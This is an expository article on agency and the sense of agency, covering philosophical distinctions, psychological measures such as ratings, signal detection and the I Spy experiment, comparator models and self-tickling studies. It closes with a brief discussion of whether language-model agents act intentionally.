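# Measuring agency in humans and machines, and whether AI systems act intentionally

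## Acting, feeling in control and having an intention: the basic terms

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely being moved or causing something. The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about what it takes to act. Psychologists and neuroscientists have mostly studied the sense of agency, which they try to measure with questionnaires and timing tasks. More recently, researchers have begun to ask similar questions about AI systems, some of which companies already sell as "agents".

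A woman presses a key and hears a tone a quarter of a second later. Many experiments on the sense of agency use some version of this event. She wanted the tone, she pressed the key to get it, the press caused it, and it seems to her that she made it happen. These four facts normally occur together, so experimenters have to change the event to show that they are separate.

### One key press and three variants

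| What happens | Does she act? | Does her hand cause the tone? | Is she trying to produce the tone? | Does the tone seem to be her doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She presses the key to hear the tone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A machine pushes her finger onto the key | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| The key is dead, but she believes it works, and a computer happens to play the tone just after she presses | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
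| She reaches for a cup and her hand catches the key | Yes: she reaches | Yes | No | Unclear |

When the machine pushes her finger, the finger is a cause, but she is not acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, there are agents, in a very broad sense, wherever things enter into causal relations. By that standard, her finger acts on the key much as fire acts on a log. The usual sense is far narrower and covers the performance of intentional actions, the things somebody does on purpose. Wittgenstein asked what remains if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats this as the classic form of the question of what an action is. The machine does something close to that subtraction, because the finger still goes down but whatever made the ordinary press an action is missing.

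Researchers can create a case like this in the laboratory. In *Measures of agency*, Grünbaum and Christensen (2020) describe an experiment of their own in which a mechanical device extended participants' fingers, timed to match average human reaction times. Participants could be truly unsure whether they or the device had made the movement. The researchers could tell by using electrodes over the finger muscles, which recorded a burst of activity only when the movement was voluntary.

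The accident is trickier because the woman does act. She reaches for the cup on purpose. Philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson would say that one event has two descriptions, "reaching for the cup" and "pressing the key", and is intentional only under the first. In their standard example, a person turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. The person did both things, but only turning on the light was intentional. By the same reasoning, the woman did press the key, though not intentionally. If a spasm had thrown her hand onto the key, the event would not have been intentional under any description, and so would not have been an action. We can therefore answer the question "did she do it intentionally?" only once we know which description of the event is meant.

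An intention is a state of aiming at or being committed to doing something. It differs from a wish, because someone may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can provide them, yet take no step towards going until they intend to. For reasons like this, most philosophers of action now think that intentions do not reduce to desires plus beliefs. An intention can also exist without action, as when the woman means to press the key in ten seconds and then forgets.

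It is also not enough for intentional action that a wish causes the wished-for result. In *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019) give the example of Bill, who hides in a tree to shoot Joe. The thought of killing Joe makes Bill so nervous that he trembles, falls, and shoots Joe by mistake on the way down. Bill's wish to kill Joe caused the death, but he had no control over the shot and did not fire it intentionally.

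Intentionality is the property of being about something, as beliefs and sentences are, and is different from having an intention. In the dead-key example, the woman's belief that the key makes the tone is false, but it is still about the key. A label reading "press for tone" is also about the key, though a label has no intentions. Writers on action, including those of both encyclopedia entries, also use "intentionality" to mean that somebody did something on purpose. Confusing the two meanings makes it easy to infer "this system aims to press the key" from "this system produces sentences about pressing the key", which doesn't follow.

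The dead key also shows the difference between the sense of agency and actual control. She pressed it intentionally, trying to make the tone, and she will probably think and feel that she made it, although she did not. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* (Braun, Debener and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar experiment. Participants pressed a key to stop a square that was racing round a grid. A black square then appeared, supposedly marking where either their own square or the computer's had been when they pressed, and they rated how strongly they felt they had controlled its position. In most conditions the experimenters had fixed the position beforehand. Participants still reported more control when they had been shown the position in advance, even if it was shown too briefly for them to notice.

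The woman is wrong about the tone but right about her finger. Grünbaum and Christensen call her sense of agency over the tone external and her sense of agency over her finger bodily, and they complain that experimenters often fail to say which kind they are studying. Bonicalzi and Haggard illustrate the difference with a firing squad. By custom one of the rifles holds a blank, so a member of the squad may doubt that his shot killed anyone, but he is likely to know whether he pulled the trigger.

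### Owning a movement and being its author

When a machine pushes a woman's finger, it is still her finger that moves. Gallagher (2000), in *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, uses cases like this to distinguish the sense of ownership from the sense of agency. The sense of ownership is the sense that I am the one undergoing an experience, for instance that my body is moving, whether or not I am moving it. The sense of agency is the sense that I am causing the action. In ordinary voluntary movement the two occur together and we can't tell them apart. But if somebody pushes me from behind, or a doctor lifts my arm, I have no doubt that I am the one who moved, even though I don't feel that I caused the movement.

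Gallagher applies the same distinction to thoughts. Some patients with schizophrenia report that another person puts thoughts into their minds. One patient attributed these thoughts to a man named Chris but said they felt just like her own mind working. Gallagher thinks she still has the sense that the thoughts occur in her stream of consciousness but has lost the sense of being their author.

"Ownership" has at least two meanings in this literature. Body ownership is the experience that a body part is one's own, and an experimenter can induce it for a rubber hand that never moves. Action ownership is the experience that a movement is one's own. A machine could have a counterpart of action ownership without any experience if it internally marked which outputs it generated and which came from elsewhere.

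De Haan and de Bruin (2010), in *Reconstructing the minimal self*, disputed that ownership and agency are separable. They re-examined the examples that Gallagher and others rely on and argued that the two are closely related, influence each other and come in blends. Part of this view is compatible with the pushed-finger case, which shows that a person can have one experience with little or none of the other, but leaves open how much each affects the other when both are present.

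### Feeling that I did it and judging that I did it

Suppose that after the accident with the cup the woman hears the tone, sees nobody else in the room, notices her hand beside the key and concludes that she must have caused it. She judges that she was the agent without much experience of having acted. In *The experience of agency*, Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013) distinguish the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency, using terms they proposed in 2008. The feeling is an automatic, non-conceptual registration of whether I am the agent. The judgement is the formation of a belief about who initiated the movement. It normally draws on the feeling, but also on context, background beliefs and social norms, so the two can differ. The reverse mismatch could occur if somebody tells the woman that the key doesn't work and she believes it, but she still feels that she caused the next well-timed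 tone.

Synofzik and colleagues use the distinction to argue against theories that rely on a single mechanism. A mechanism that compares the predicted result of a movement with the actual one might explain the feeling of agency, but it cannot explain how someone infers from an empty room that they caused something. A theory on which people work out afterwards what they must have done can explain that inference but has trouble explaining the feeling. Crickets can tell their own sounds from outside sounds, presumably without reasoning about who made them.

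The crickets also show that the word "feeling" is ambiguous. If the feeling of agency is just a registration, a cricket may have it, and so might a fairly simple machine. Other researchers mean something the subject is aware of, and Grünbaum and Christensen quote one definition that refers to a "buzz of being in control". A nervous system could register agency without any such awareness. Grünbaum (2015), in *The feeling of agency hypothesis*, argues that experimenters have not shown their results to be any more probable if motor control produces a distinctive feeling than if it runs largely without consciousness. Direct evidence for the widely used distinction between the feeling and the judgement of agency was also thin. In 2018, Braun and colleagues knew of only one empirical study of how the two interact, though that study did find that they can diverge.

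### Standing in for what nobody can observe

An experimenter cannot observe the woman's sense of agency directly, so they need an operational measure. This is an observable quantity that stands in for something unobserved, as the height of a mercury column stands in for temperature.

Explicit measures rely on what participants report. In a 2005 experiment that Grünbaum and Christensen discuss, Sato and Yasuda taught participants which of two buttons produced which of two tones. Each time participants then pressed a button, they heard either the expected tone or the other one, immediately or after a delay of up to 600 milliseconds. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with the statement "I was the one who produced the tone."

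Experimenters using implicit measures infer the experience of agency from a correlate of voluntary action, without asking participants to report it. One such correlate is intentional binding, in which people perceive the interval between a voluntary press and the tone it produces as shorter than it is. Another is sensory attenuation, in which people perceive stimuli they produced themselves as weaker. According to Bonicalzi and Haggard, researchers generally prefer implicit measures because they think these avoid personal biases about taking credit. But a shortened interval is evidence about feeling in control only if there is an independent reason to link the two, whereas a report of feeling in control is at least about that feeling.

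Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. Doubts about it arise quickly, even with an explicit measure such as Sato and Yasuda's statement, "I was the one who produced the tone." Grünbaum and Christensen point out that this could be a claim about what caused the tone, which is true or false, or a description of how strong an inner experience was, which nobody else can check. If the woman with the dead key answers 90, she is wrong about the cause but may be describing her experience exactly right.

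Researchers can't observe the experience directly, but they can test the validity of different measures by checking whether they agree. If ratings, binding and attenuation all measured a single sense of agency, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Grünbaum and Christensen cite several studies that found no such relation, either between binding and attenuation or between implicit measures and ratings, although later comparisons of ratings with binding gave varying results. They conclude that "sense of agency" names up to four things. It has a bodily and an external version, and each can be either an ability, which an experimenter scores for accuracy (can the participant tell whether she or the device moved her finger?), or a felt quality, which the participant can only describe. This is a reasonable diagnosis, but the missing correlations don't require it,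 because noisy measures of the same thing will also correlate weakly.

Researchers have to infer an experience of control from a number, and then make a separate inference from that experience to intentional action. Even a perfect measure of the experience would leave the second inference uncertain. With the dead key, a perfect measure of the woman's sense of having produced the tone would give a high reading even though she had not produced it.

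### What engineers mean by an AI agent

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token, usually at random weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The numbers the network computes internally on each run are its activations, which researchers with access to the network can read and change. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a model that continues documents. Post-training then uses example conversations and scores for good and bad answers to shape it into an assistant. Because the network continues whatever text it receives, somebody else can write the opening words of the assistant's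 reply, and the network will carry on as if it had written them. Engineers call this insertion a prefill. The model also uses tools through text. It produces a request in an agreed format, for instance to search the web or run code, and a surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the network again. An AI agent, in the engineering sense, is a model that works through a task over many steps in such a loop.

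The variants of the key press have rough counterparts in language models. A prefill, which places words in the model's turn that the model did not generate, resembles the pushed finger. A surrounding program that ignores the model's request and returns an invented result resembles the dead key. The cases are alike only in their causal set-up. This likeness makes experiments possible, but it does not by itself show whether the model registers the difference, let alone whether it experiences anything.

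Whether such a system is an agent in the philosophical sense is disputed. The AI research consortium IVADO held a symposium on the word in May 2026, and *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) records no agreement. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre accepted that AI agents interact with their surroundings and adapt, but said that agency in the philosopher's sense also requires pursuing one's own ends, and that people assign these systems theirs. Anandi Hattiangadi held that current language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and so are not agents in any meaningful sense. Dominic Martin required only some representation of the world, something like goals or preferences, and the capacity to act on both, and suggested that the threshold may be lower than people assume. Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whom biology and socialization also shape.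 This is a problem for any test based on where a goal came from, because many human goals would fail it too.

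## Ratings of control and tests of detecting it

The simplest way to study people's sense of agency is to ask them about it, usually straight after a trial. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) had people press a key that produced tones, then asked how confident they felt that their presses had produced them. In *Sense of Agency*, Mahdinia, Lindor and colleagues (2024) asked, "To what extent did you feel in control during the past 10 trials?" Both experiments used a nine-point scale, but the same person could answer the two questions differently. If every press produced a tone of random pitch, someone could be certain of having caused the tones and still feel little control over them.

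Other researchers have people rate several statements about one experience. Polito and colleagues developed a ten-item scale for hypnosis. The virtual-reality study *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues on Embodiment, Agency, and Presence in Virtual Reality* adapted it for general use. The scale gives separate scores for how involuntary and how effortless the experience seemed, because an action can feel easy without feeling chosen.

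### Lasting beliefs about control

*The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) was designed to measure what people believe about their control in general, apart from any particular action. Respondents rate 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements are about having control, for example that they fully control what they do, or that it is up to them whether and when to act. Others are about lacking it, for example that their body moves automatically, that the results of their actions usually surprise them, or that they feel like a robot under somebody else's remote control.

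Tapal and colleagues expected all the answers to reflect one underlying belief, but two factors, which they called positive and negative agency, better fitted the answers of 236 students. The two correlated at only −0.39, so people who felt in charge did not reliably reject the statements about lacking control. The correlation was almost the same in a sample of 408 Israeli adults, and Bart, Wenke and Rieger (2023), in *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale*, found the same two factors. However, the factors divide the statements exactly by whether they affirm or deny control, so the split may partly reflect how people respond to positive and negative wording.

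The scores are fairly stable. When 91 of the students answered again two months later, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.78 for positive agency and 0.74 for negative agency. Positive agency correlated at 0.49 with belief in free will and at −0.35 with an external locus of control, the belief that outside forces decide what happens in one's life. Tapal and colleagues interpret these modest correlations as a sign that the scale measures something distinct from both. But the scale measures a standing belief, and somebody who generally feels in control may still feel no control over a particular tone.

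### Finding what one controls

A control-detection task, unlike these questions, has a right answer that the experimenter knows. In a typical version, a person moves a hand out of sight while several dots move on a screen. The person has to find the one dot that follows the hand, while the others replay movements recorded earlier. With four dots, a guess is right a quarter of the time. The experimenter can make the task harder by blending the person's movement with a recorded one.

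In a simpler version there is only one dot, and the person says whether they control it. A hit is a "yes" when they do, and a false alarm is a "yes" when they don't. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the perception of faint signals, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a proportion into the point that has that proportion of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.5) = 0. z(0.8) is about 0.84, and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Someone with 80% hits and 20% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68.

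The formula is based on the idea that each trial gives the person some evidence of control, which varies from trial to trial but is stronger on average when they really have control. They say "yes" whenever the evidence passes their own threshold. If the evidence forms bell curves of equal width for trials with and without control, d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold raises both hits and false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged. A second quantity, c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)], gives the position of the threshold, and a negative c means the person is inclined to say "yes".

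Take three imaginary people who control the dot on half of the trials:

| | Hits | False alarms | "Yes" on all trials | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 20% | 50% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 95% | 48.5% | about 72% | 1.68 | −0.80 |
| Cara | 72% | 72% | 72% | 0 | −0.58 |

Ann and Ben are equally good at telling when they have control, but Ben claims it more freely. Cara can't tell at all. A researcher who only averaged their answers would find Ben and Cara alike and Ann less in control than either. An average rating of 7 out of 9 is also ambiguous, since it could come from a keen sense of control or a tendency to give high ratings. Comparing each person's ratings across controlled and uncontrolled trials helps, though the size of the difference still depends on how much of the scale that person uses. Experimenters need to know which trials were controlled more than they need a better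 scale. With that knowledge, they can calculate a d′ even from graded ratings, by treating each point on the scale as a possible threshold.

Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, used the method to study why people claim control they lack. Each of 48 adults made anticlockwise circles with a hidden hand while watching a dot circle on a screen. On half of the 300 trials the dot followed the hand, and on the rest it replayed the path from an earlier trial. Participants knew that both kinds were equally common. They claimed control on 88% of the trials where they had it and on 36% of those where they didn't. The average d′ was 1.24 and the average c was −0.71, so they could tell the difference but leaned towards "yes". (Putting the two average rates into the formula above gives a d′ of about 1.53. Yon and colleagues calculated theirs for each participant,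 by a method set out in a supplement.)

People might lean towards claiming control because they overestimate their powers or, as Yon and colleagues suspected, because the uncontrolled dot sometimes happened to move like the hand. Participants did claim control of that dot more often when the two paths matched closely. The researchers then simulated participants who responded only to the match, with no built-in preference for "yes". The simulated participants also leaned towards claiming control, with an average c of −0.22, though this was less than a third of the real leaning. In a further model, sensitivity to the match accounted for about two thirds of the variation between people in how far they leaned, and adding a general bias hardly improved the prediction. A negative c is therefore not enough to show that people have an inflated belief in their own control.

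A high d′ doesn't show that someone feels in control either, since a bystander who could see both hand and dot might do the task just as well. In Grünbaum and Christensen's terms, it measures an ability without establishing a felt quality. The ability may still matter for action. *Perception and control*, a 2021 study, separately measured how well people noticed gaining control and losing it, and found that the two were related in different ways to how they learned a new motor task.

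People also differ in how well they judge their own control, an ability psychologists call metacognition of control. Metcalfe and colleagues devised a game to study this, and *Association of abnormal explicit sense of agency with cerebellar impairment in myoclonus-dystonia* describes an adapted version. The player moves a cursor with a mouse to catch falling Xs and avoid Os. In some rounds the cursor responds after a random delay, and in others after a constant delay of half a second. In "magic" rounds the game secretly enlarges the catching area near an X, so the player catches more without steering any better. A player who judges control well should report less control than usual in the delayed rounds and no more than usual in the magic ones.

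### Working out afterwards that one did it

Yon's participants judged their control by how well a movement matched its apparent result. Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, proposed that people also rely on how well an event matches their own earlier thoughts. If someone in a park on a windless day twice thought that a certain branch was about to move, and each time it did, she would probably begin to feel that she was moving it. Wegner and Wheatley think that people come to feel they move their own arms in much the same way, by seeing that a thought came before the action and inferring that the thought caused it.

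According to the theory, this inference depends on three conditions. The first is priority. The thought must come before the event, but not too long before. The limit is a guess, somewhere between 3 and 30 seconds, after which the mind has usually moved on. The second is consistency, which requires the thought to fit what happens. If she thinks of the branch and a nearby chicken falls over instead, she will not feel responsible. The third is exclusivity, the absence of any other apparent cause, such as a lumberjack shaking the tree.

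Wegner and Wheatley describe an experiment by Wegner and Fuller that shows what can happen when exclusivity fails. Participants rested their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, with another person's fingers on top, and tried to sense that person's answers to easy questions. The other person was working for the experimenters and heard no questions. Participants still gave the right answer 87% of the time, but credited the other person with 37% of the influence.

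In their own "I Spy" experiment, Wegner and Wheatley tried to produce the opposite error, a sense of having intended something that another person did. Each of 51 students sat facing a confederate who posed as another participant. Both put their fingertips on a small board on top of a computer mouse and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys. About every 30 seconds they heard music, the signal to stop. Each then marked a 14-centimetre line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark to a percentage.

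On each trial the student also heard a word through headphones, such as "swan". The student believed the confederate was hearing other words, but the confederate was hearing instructions. On four trials these were to steer to a particular toy and stop there. The student heard the name of that toy 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the forced stop, or 1 second after it. On the other trials, 23 for some students and 32 for the rest, the confederate let the student decide where to stop.

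Students rated the forced stops 52% intended on average and the free ones 56%. Ratings of forced stops were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after, as the priority condition predicts. Wegner and Wheatley also checked whether hearing a toy named drew students' hands towards it. On free trials, students stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from a toy they had just heard named and 7.83 centimetres from one they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

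The evidence for the timing effect is thin. The confederate often failed to force a clean stop, so each of the four timings had usable answers from only 27 to 40 students, and only eight students had usable answers for all four. The effect was statistically significant, but not by much. The meaning of the ratings is also unclear. The students had agreed to stop during the music, so they intended to stop at about that time, even if somebody else picked the place. In *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, Reimer argues that they may have been reporting how far their hand helped to push the board, not whether an idea had caused the movement. Two people steering one board are acting jointly, and someone who cannot tell who led could sensibly mark near the middle of the line. This reading explains the middling averages well, but not why hearing a word one or five seconds before the stop should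 raise them.

No direct replication of I Spy seems to have been published, but related experiments had similar results. *Everyday Magical Powers*, by Pronin, Wegner and colleagues, found that people were more likely to think they had harmed somebody with a voodoo hex if the researchers had first led them to think ill of the victim. Spectators who had first generated positive thoughts about a basketball shooter were more likely to believe that they had influenced his success. However, studies in which a word or thought nudges people without their noticing have generally replicated poorly. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, by Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, reviewed 70 close replications of such studies and found a significant result in the original direction in only 17%. I Spy is not typical of these studies, since the students heard the words plainly, but its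 result still deserves caution because it comes from a single small experiment from 1999.

Even a solid result would not establish Wegner and Wheatley's larger claim that the feeling of willing an action never comes from the thought actually causing it. Billiard balls do move one another, even though people misjudge which ball moved another when somebody rigs the table.

### What else moves a rating

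If people partly infer their control from results, a good result should raise their ratings even when their control has not improved. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, tested this with a game in which people pressed left and right keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The computer carried out every command in one condition and ignored the wrong ones in the other, so that players had less control over the dot but it reached the square sooner. Participants reported more agency when the computer ignored their wrong commands.

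Success in games of pure chance has a similar effect. Wegner and Wheatley cite an experiment in which people who guessed right many times early on came to think they controlled the outcome. They attribute this to people usually picturing success beforehand, so that success matches the prior thought. This explanation implies that people will also think they caused a bad outcome if they had it in mind, as happened with the hex, which a simple wish to take credit would not explain.

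Instructions can affect ratings too. Wegner and Wheatley told their students that the study was about feelings of intention and how they "come and go", which more or less invited them to vary their answers. In *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to give each a different rating, even if they feel equally in control in all of them. In many experiments, ratings fall steadily as the delay between an action and its effect grows, although participants still correctly perceive that they caused the effect. Some of that decline may occur because people use the scale as they think they should.

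Experimenters can also convey to participants what they hope to find. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, tried to replicate a famous finding that words associated with old age make people walk more slowly. When they timed the walking automatically, they found no effect. They then led half of their experimenters to expect slow walking and the other half to expect the opposite, and participants slowed down only when the experimenter expected it. There is no obvious reason why ratings of control should be harder to influence than walking speed. I Spy had some protection against this, because the confederate did not hear the words and so could hardly have treated the four timings differently.

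### Why researchers still ask

Implicit measures avoid some of these problems, but they correlate weakly or not at all with ratings, and they don't always change when control does. Mahdinia and colleagues had 21 people choose a target on a screen and either steer a dot to it or watch the dot move there on its own. On average, participants rated their control at 6.30 out of 9 when they steered and 5.51 when they watched. As an implicit measure, they also estimated the time between two tones, but their estimates did not show the pattern researchers would expect if such estimates reflected the sense of agency. Knowing whether they were steering may have influenced participants' ratings. The average rating for watching was also high, perhaps because participants had chosen the target.

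Ratings are also more practical. Wen, Kuroki and Asama point out that intentional binding is so noisy that researchers have to average over many trials, and that sensory attenuation is unsuitable when the effect may come more than 200 milliseconds after the action. People can rate their control on a single trial, at any delay. A researcher can also ask the woman at the key separately about her finger, the tone, and whether she meant to press, and her answers can differ.

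## Prediction and comparison: how a system could tell its own actions

Ratings can show when people feel in control, but not how a nervous system distinguishes the movements it makes from those caused by something else. The most influential explanation is the comparator model, which comes from research on motor control. In this model, a mechanism called a comparator compares the predicted result of an action with the actual result.

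Hermann von Helmholtz found an early example by pressing on his own eyelid. The world seemed to move, which doesn't happen during ordinary eye movements. In his explanation, as described in *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, the brain works out where the eye is pointing from a copy of the commands it sends to the eye muscles. A finger moves the eye without any such command, so the brain treats the shift in the image as movement in the world.

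### From a command to a mismatch

Suppose the woman at the key reaches for a cup 30 centimetres away. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, set out a model of how the nervous system controls such a movement. In simplified form, it has six steps:

1. Her goal specifies a desired state, a hand on the cup.
2. An inverse model works out a motor command, the pattern of muscle contractions that should bring her hand there.
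3. The command goes to the muscles, and a copy of it, the efference copy, goes to a forward model.
4. The forward model uses the copy to predict where her hand will be and what she will feel.
5. Her hand moves, and her skin, muscles and eyes send back the actual feedback.
6. A comparator finds the difference between the prediction and the feedback. If it is small, the movement counts as self-produced. If it is large, something outside has probably interfered.

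The brain would need such predictions even if nobody ever felt in control. As *Cortical candidates for self-other distinction based on visual and action cues* explains, feedback reaches the brain only after a substantial delay, so a system that relied on it would correct its mistakes late. With a forward model, it can compare the predicted outcome with the desired one and adjust the command before any feedback arrives. Theories of the sense of agency mostly rely on the later comparison, between prediction and feedback. The mismatch is:

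e = y − ŷ, where ŷ = F(x, u)

Here x is the estimated starting position of the hand, u is the copy of the command, F is the forward model, ŷ is the predicted feedback and y is the actual feedback. In the simplest version of the theory, a movement counts as one's own if the size of e is below some threshold.

As an invented example for the reach, suppose the threshold is 2 centimetres and the forward model predicts that her hand will have travelled 15 centimetres after a third of a second. If the feedback shows that it has travelled 14.5, e is −0.5 and the movement counts as hers. If somebody knocks her arm and the feedback shows 9, e is −6, which is well over the threshold in size. If she is resting and somebody else moves her hand 15 centimetres, there is no command to copy, so the forward model predicts no movement and e is 15.

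The woman whose arm somebody knocks is still reaching for the cup on purpose. A large e alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether an action is not one's own or is one's own but going wrong. A beginner at darts whose throw goes wide, for example, usually still recognizes the throw as their own.

People are also unaware of many of these errors, though the motor system can evidently still use them. Blakemore and colleagues describe an experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod in which participants drew a line on a computer screen without seeing their hand. The screen showed a distorted path, so they had to move their hand well off course to make the line look straight. They did so but reported no deviation. In another experiment, when a target jumped, participants' hands began correcting for the jump more than 200 milliseconds before the participants became aware of it.

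### Why it is hard to tickle oneself

If the brain predicts the results of its own movements, it could use the predictions to turn down sensations that provide no new information. This would explain sensory attenuation.

Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, tested this idea with two robots. One robot stroked the participant's right palm, either by itself or by copying the movements the participant made with the left hand on the other robot. Participants rated the strokes they produced themselves as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than those the robot made by itself.

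The researchers then changed the relation between the movement and the touch, as Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (1999) describe in *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation*. The touch, from a piece of soft foam, came 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds after the movement, and ratings of tickliness rose steadily as the delay increased from 0 to 200 milliseconds. None of the participants had noticed the delays. In another condition, the foam moved at an angle of 30, 60 or 90 degrees to the direction of the left hand, and tickliness rose with the angle. The left hand always made the same movement and the palm always received the same stroke, so a general numbing during movement does not easily explain these results.

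The same team scanned the brains of six people while either the participant or an experimenter moved a piece of foam against the participant's palm. The secondary somatosensory cortex, an area that processes touch, was less active when participants produced the touch themselves. Part of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, was less active when a movement produced a touch than when it didn't. Activity in the cerebellum also predicted activity in the touch areas during self-produced touch, but not during touch by the experimenter. Blakemore and colleagues concluded that the cerebellum helps to predict the touch and supplies the signal that weakens the sensation. The scans fit this account but don't establish it, because the study had only six participants and a correlation between two areas doesn't show that one influences the other.

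In the force-matching task, people show how strong a touch felt by reproducing it, rather than by rating it as they do with tickliness. In the classic version, described in *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement*, a motor briefly presses a probe onto the participant's left index finger. The participant then tries to reproduce the force on that finger by pressing a sensor just above it with the right index finger. People consistently press too hard, which suggests that the force feels weaker when they produce it. If they control the motor with a slider instead, they match the force accurately.

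*Functional Connectivity between the Cerebellum and Somatosensory Areas* reports a version in which 28 people matched six levels of force in three ways: by pressing a sensor directly above the left finger, by pressing one 25 centimetres to the side, and by using a slider. The method had a highly reliable effect on the forces they produced (F(2,54) = 121, where a value near 1 would be expected if the method made no difference). But it accounted for only about 2% of the total variation in those forces, while the level of force participants were trying to match accounted for 52%.

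Researchers disagree about how the brain calculates the attenuation. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* proposes that the brain divides the sensation by an amount that depends on the prediction, instead of subtracting the prediction as in the formula above. Because the predictions are noisy, weakened sensations should also vary more from trial to trial under this model.

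### Whether attenuation is specific to one's own actions

People who use the slider move it on purpose, cause the force on their finger, and presumably know that they cause it, yet they show none of the usual overshoot. Attenuation in this task therefore seems to depend on a familiar bodily relation between a movement and a touch, so its absence doesn't show that somebody lacks control.

Some attenuation can also occur without a motor command. *Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* describes a machine that Weiskrantz and colleagues built to compare three kinds of tickling. People were least ticklish when they moved the device themselves and most ticklish when somebody else did. The result was in between when their hand moved with the device but they issued no command, so feeling one's hand move seems to be enough for part of the effect. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle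 suppression* also describes evidence that animals respond less to tickling by others while they touch themselves. A forward model of an animal's own movements would not predict what another's fingers will do, so this looks more like a broad dampening of touch.

Even newborn babies respond differently to their own touch. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019) discusses a study by Rochat and colleagues of rooting, the reflex that a touch on the cheek triggers. Babies rooted almost three times as often when the touch came from outside as when they touched themselves. A comparator could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that a baby who touches its own cheek feels the touch in both cheek and hand.

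*Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* explains the force-matching results differently, proposing that the brain has less confidence in its estimates of self-produced sensations. A simulation based on this idea reproduced the excessive pressing, so force matching alone can't establish that the brain cancels a specific predicted touch. The tickling experiments are better evidence for that, because dampening that lasted throughout the movement would not explain why a delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds matters.

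People can also learn to expect a delay. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, 30 volunteers practised tickling themselves through two robots, for 50 trials with no delay and 50 with a delay of 150 milliseconds. This learning supports the idea of a forward model. It also means that attenuation depends on what has usually followed a movement, which is different from whether the person caused or intended this particular touch.

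### Matching a prediction or matching a goal

When an ordinary action succeeds, the result matches both the prediction and the goal. In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) tested which match matters by separating the two. In two experiments, each with 16 participants, people moved a pen across a tablet with their arm covered, aiming an invisible cursor at a target on a screen. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but on some trials the colour was false. Participants then rated how responsible they felt for the colour, from 0 (no control) to 100 (full control).

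If someone aims badly, a reasonably accurate forward model would predict a miss from the command. According to the comparator model, the person should then feel a strong sense of agency if the target turns red, as predicted, and a weak one if it falsely turns green. Schreiner and colleagues favour a simpler model, in which people compare the result directly with their goal and so should feel more control whenever the target turns green.

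Their ratings varied with the colour. In the first experiment, matching the goal had an estimated effect of 10.4 points, and matching the prediction had an estimated effect of −1.9. In the second, which allowed false feedback after larger misses, the corresponding estimates for hits and the nearest misses were 19.3 and 0.6. Once the researchers took the colour into account, the size of a miss made no detectable difference to the ratings.

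This is strong evidence that goals affect ratings, but it is weaker evidence against an effect of predictions. Participants missed on 69% of trials in one experiment and 76% in the other, and it is unclear whether their nervous systems registered the misses. Schreiner and colleagues checked whether people moved more slowly after an error, as they often do, and found that they didn't. They reply that a comparator too imprecise to detect a clear miss would be little use, and that defending the model by saying the misses went undetected makes it almost impossible to refute. They also concede that green was both the goal and the good outcome, so people may simply have been taking credit for success.

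An earlier experiment by Sato and Yasuda, which Schreiner and colleagues discuss, suggests that predictions do affect how much control people feel. When participants pressed the wrong button, they reported less control if the button produced a tone other than its usual one. However, the analysis excluded errors that participants hadn't noticed, and those may be the cases in which a wrong press produced the tone they wanted. In a typing experiment that Schreiner and colleagues also cite, a computer secretly corrected some of the typists' mistakes and inserted others. Typists took responsibility for what appeared on the screen, including errors they had not made.

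### What a match leaves unexplained

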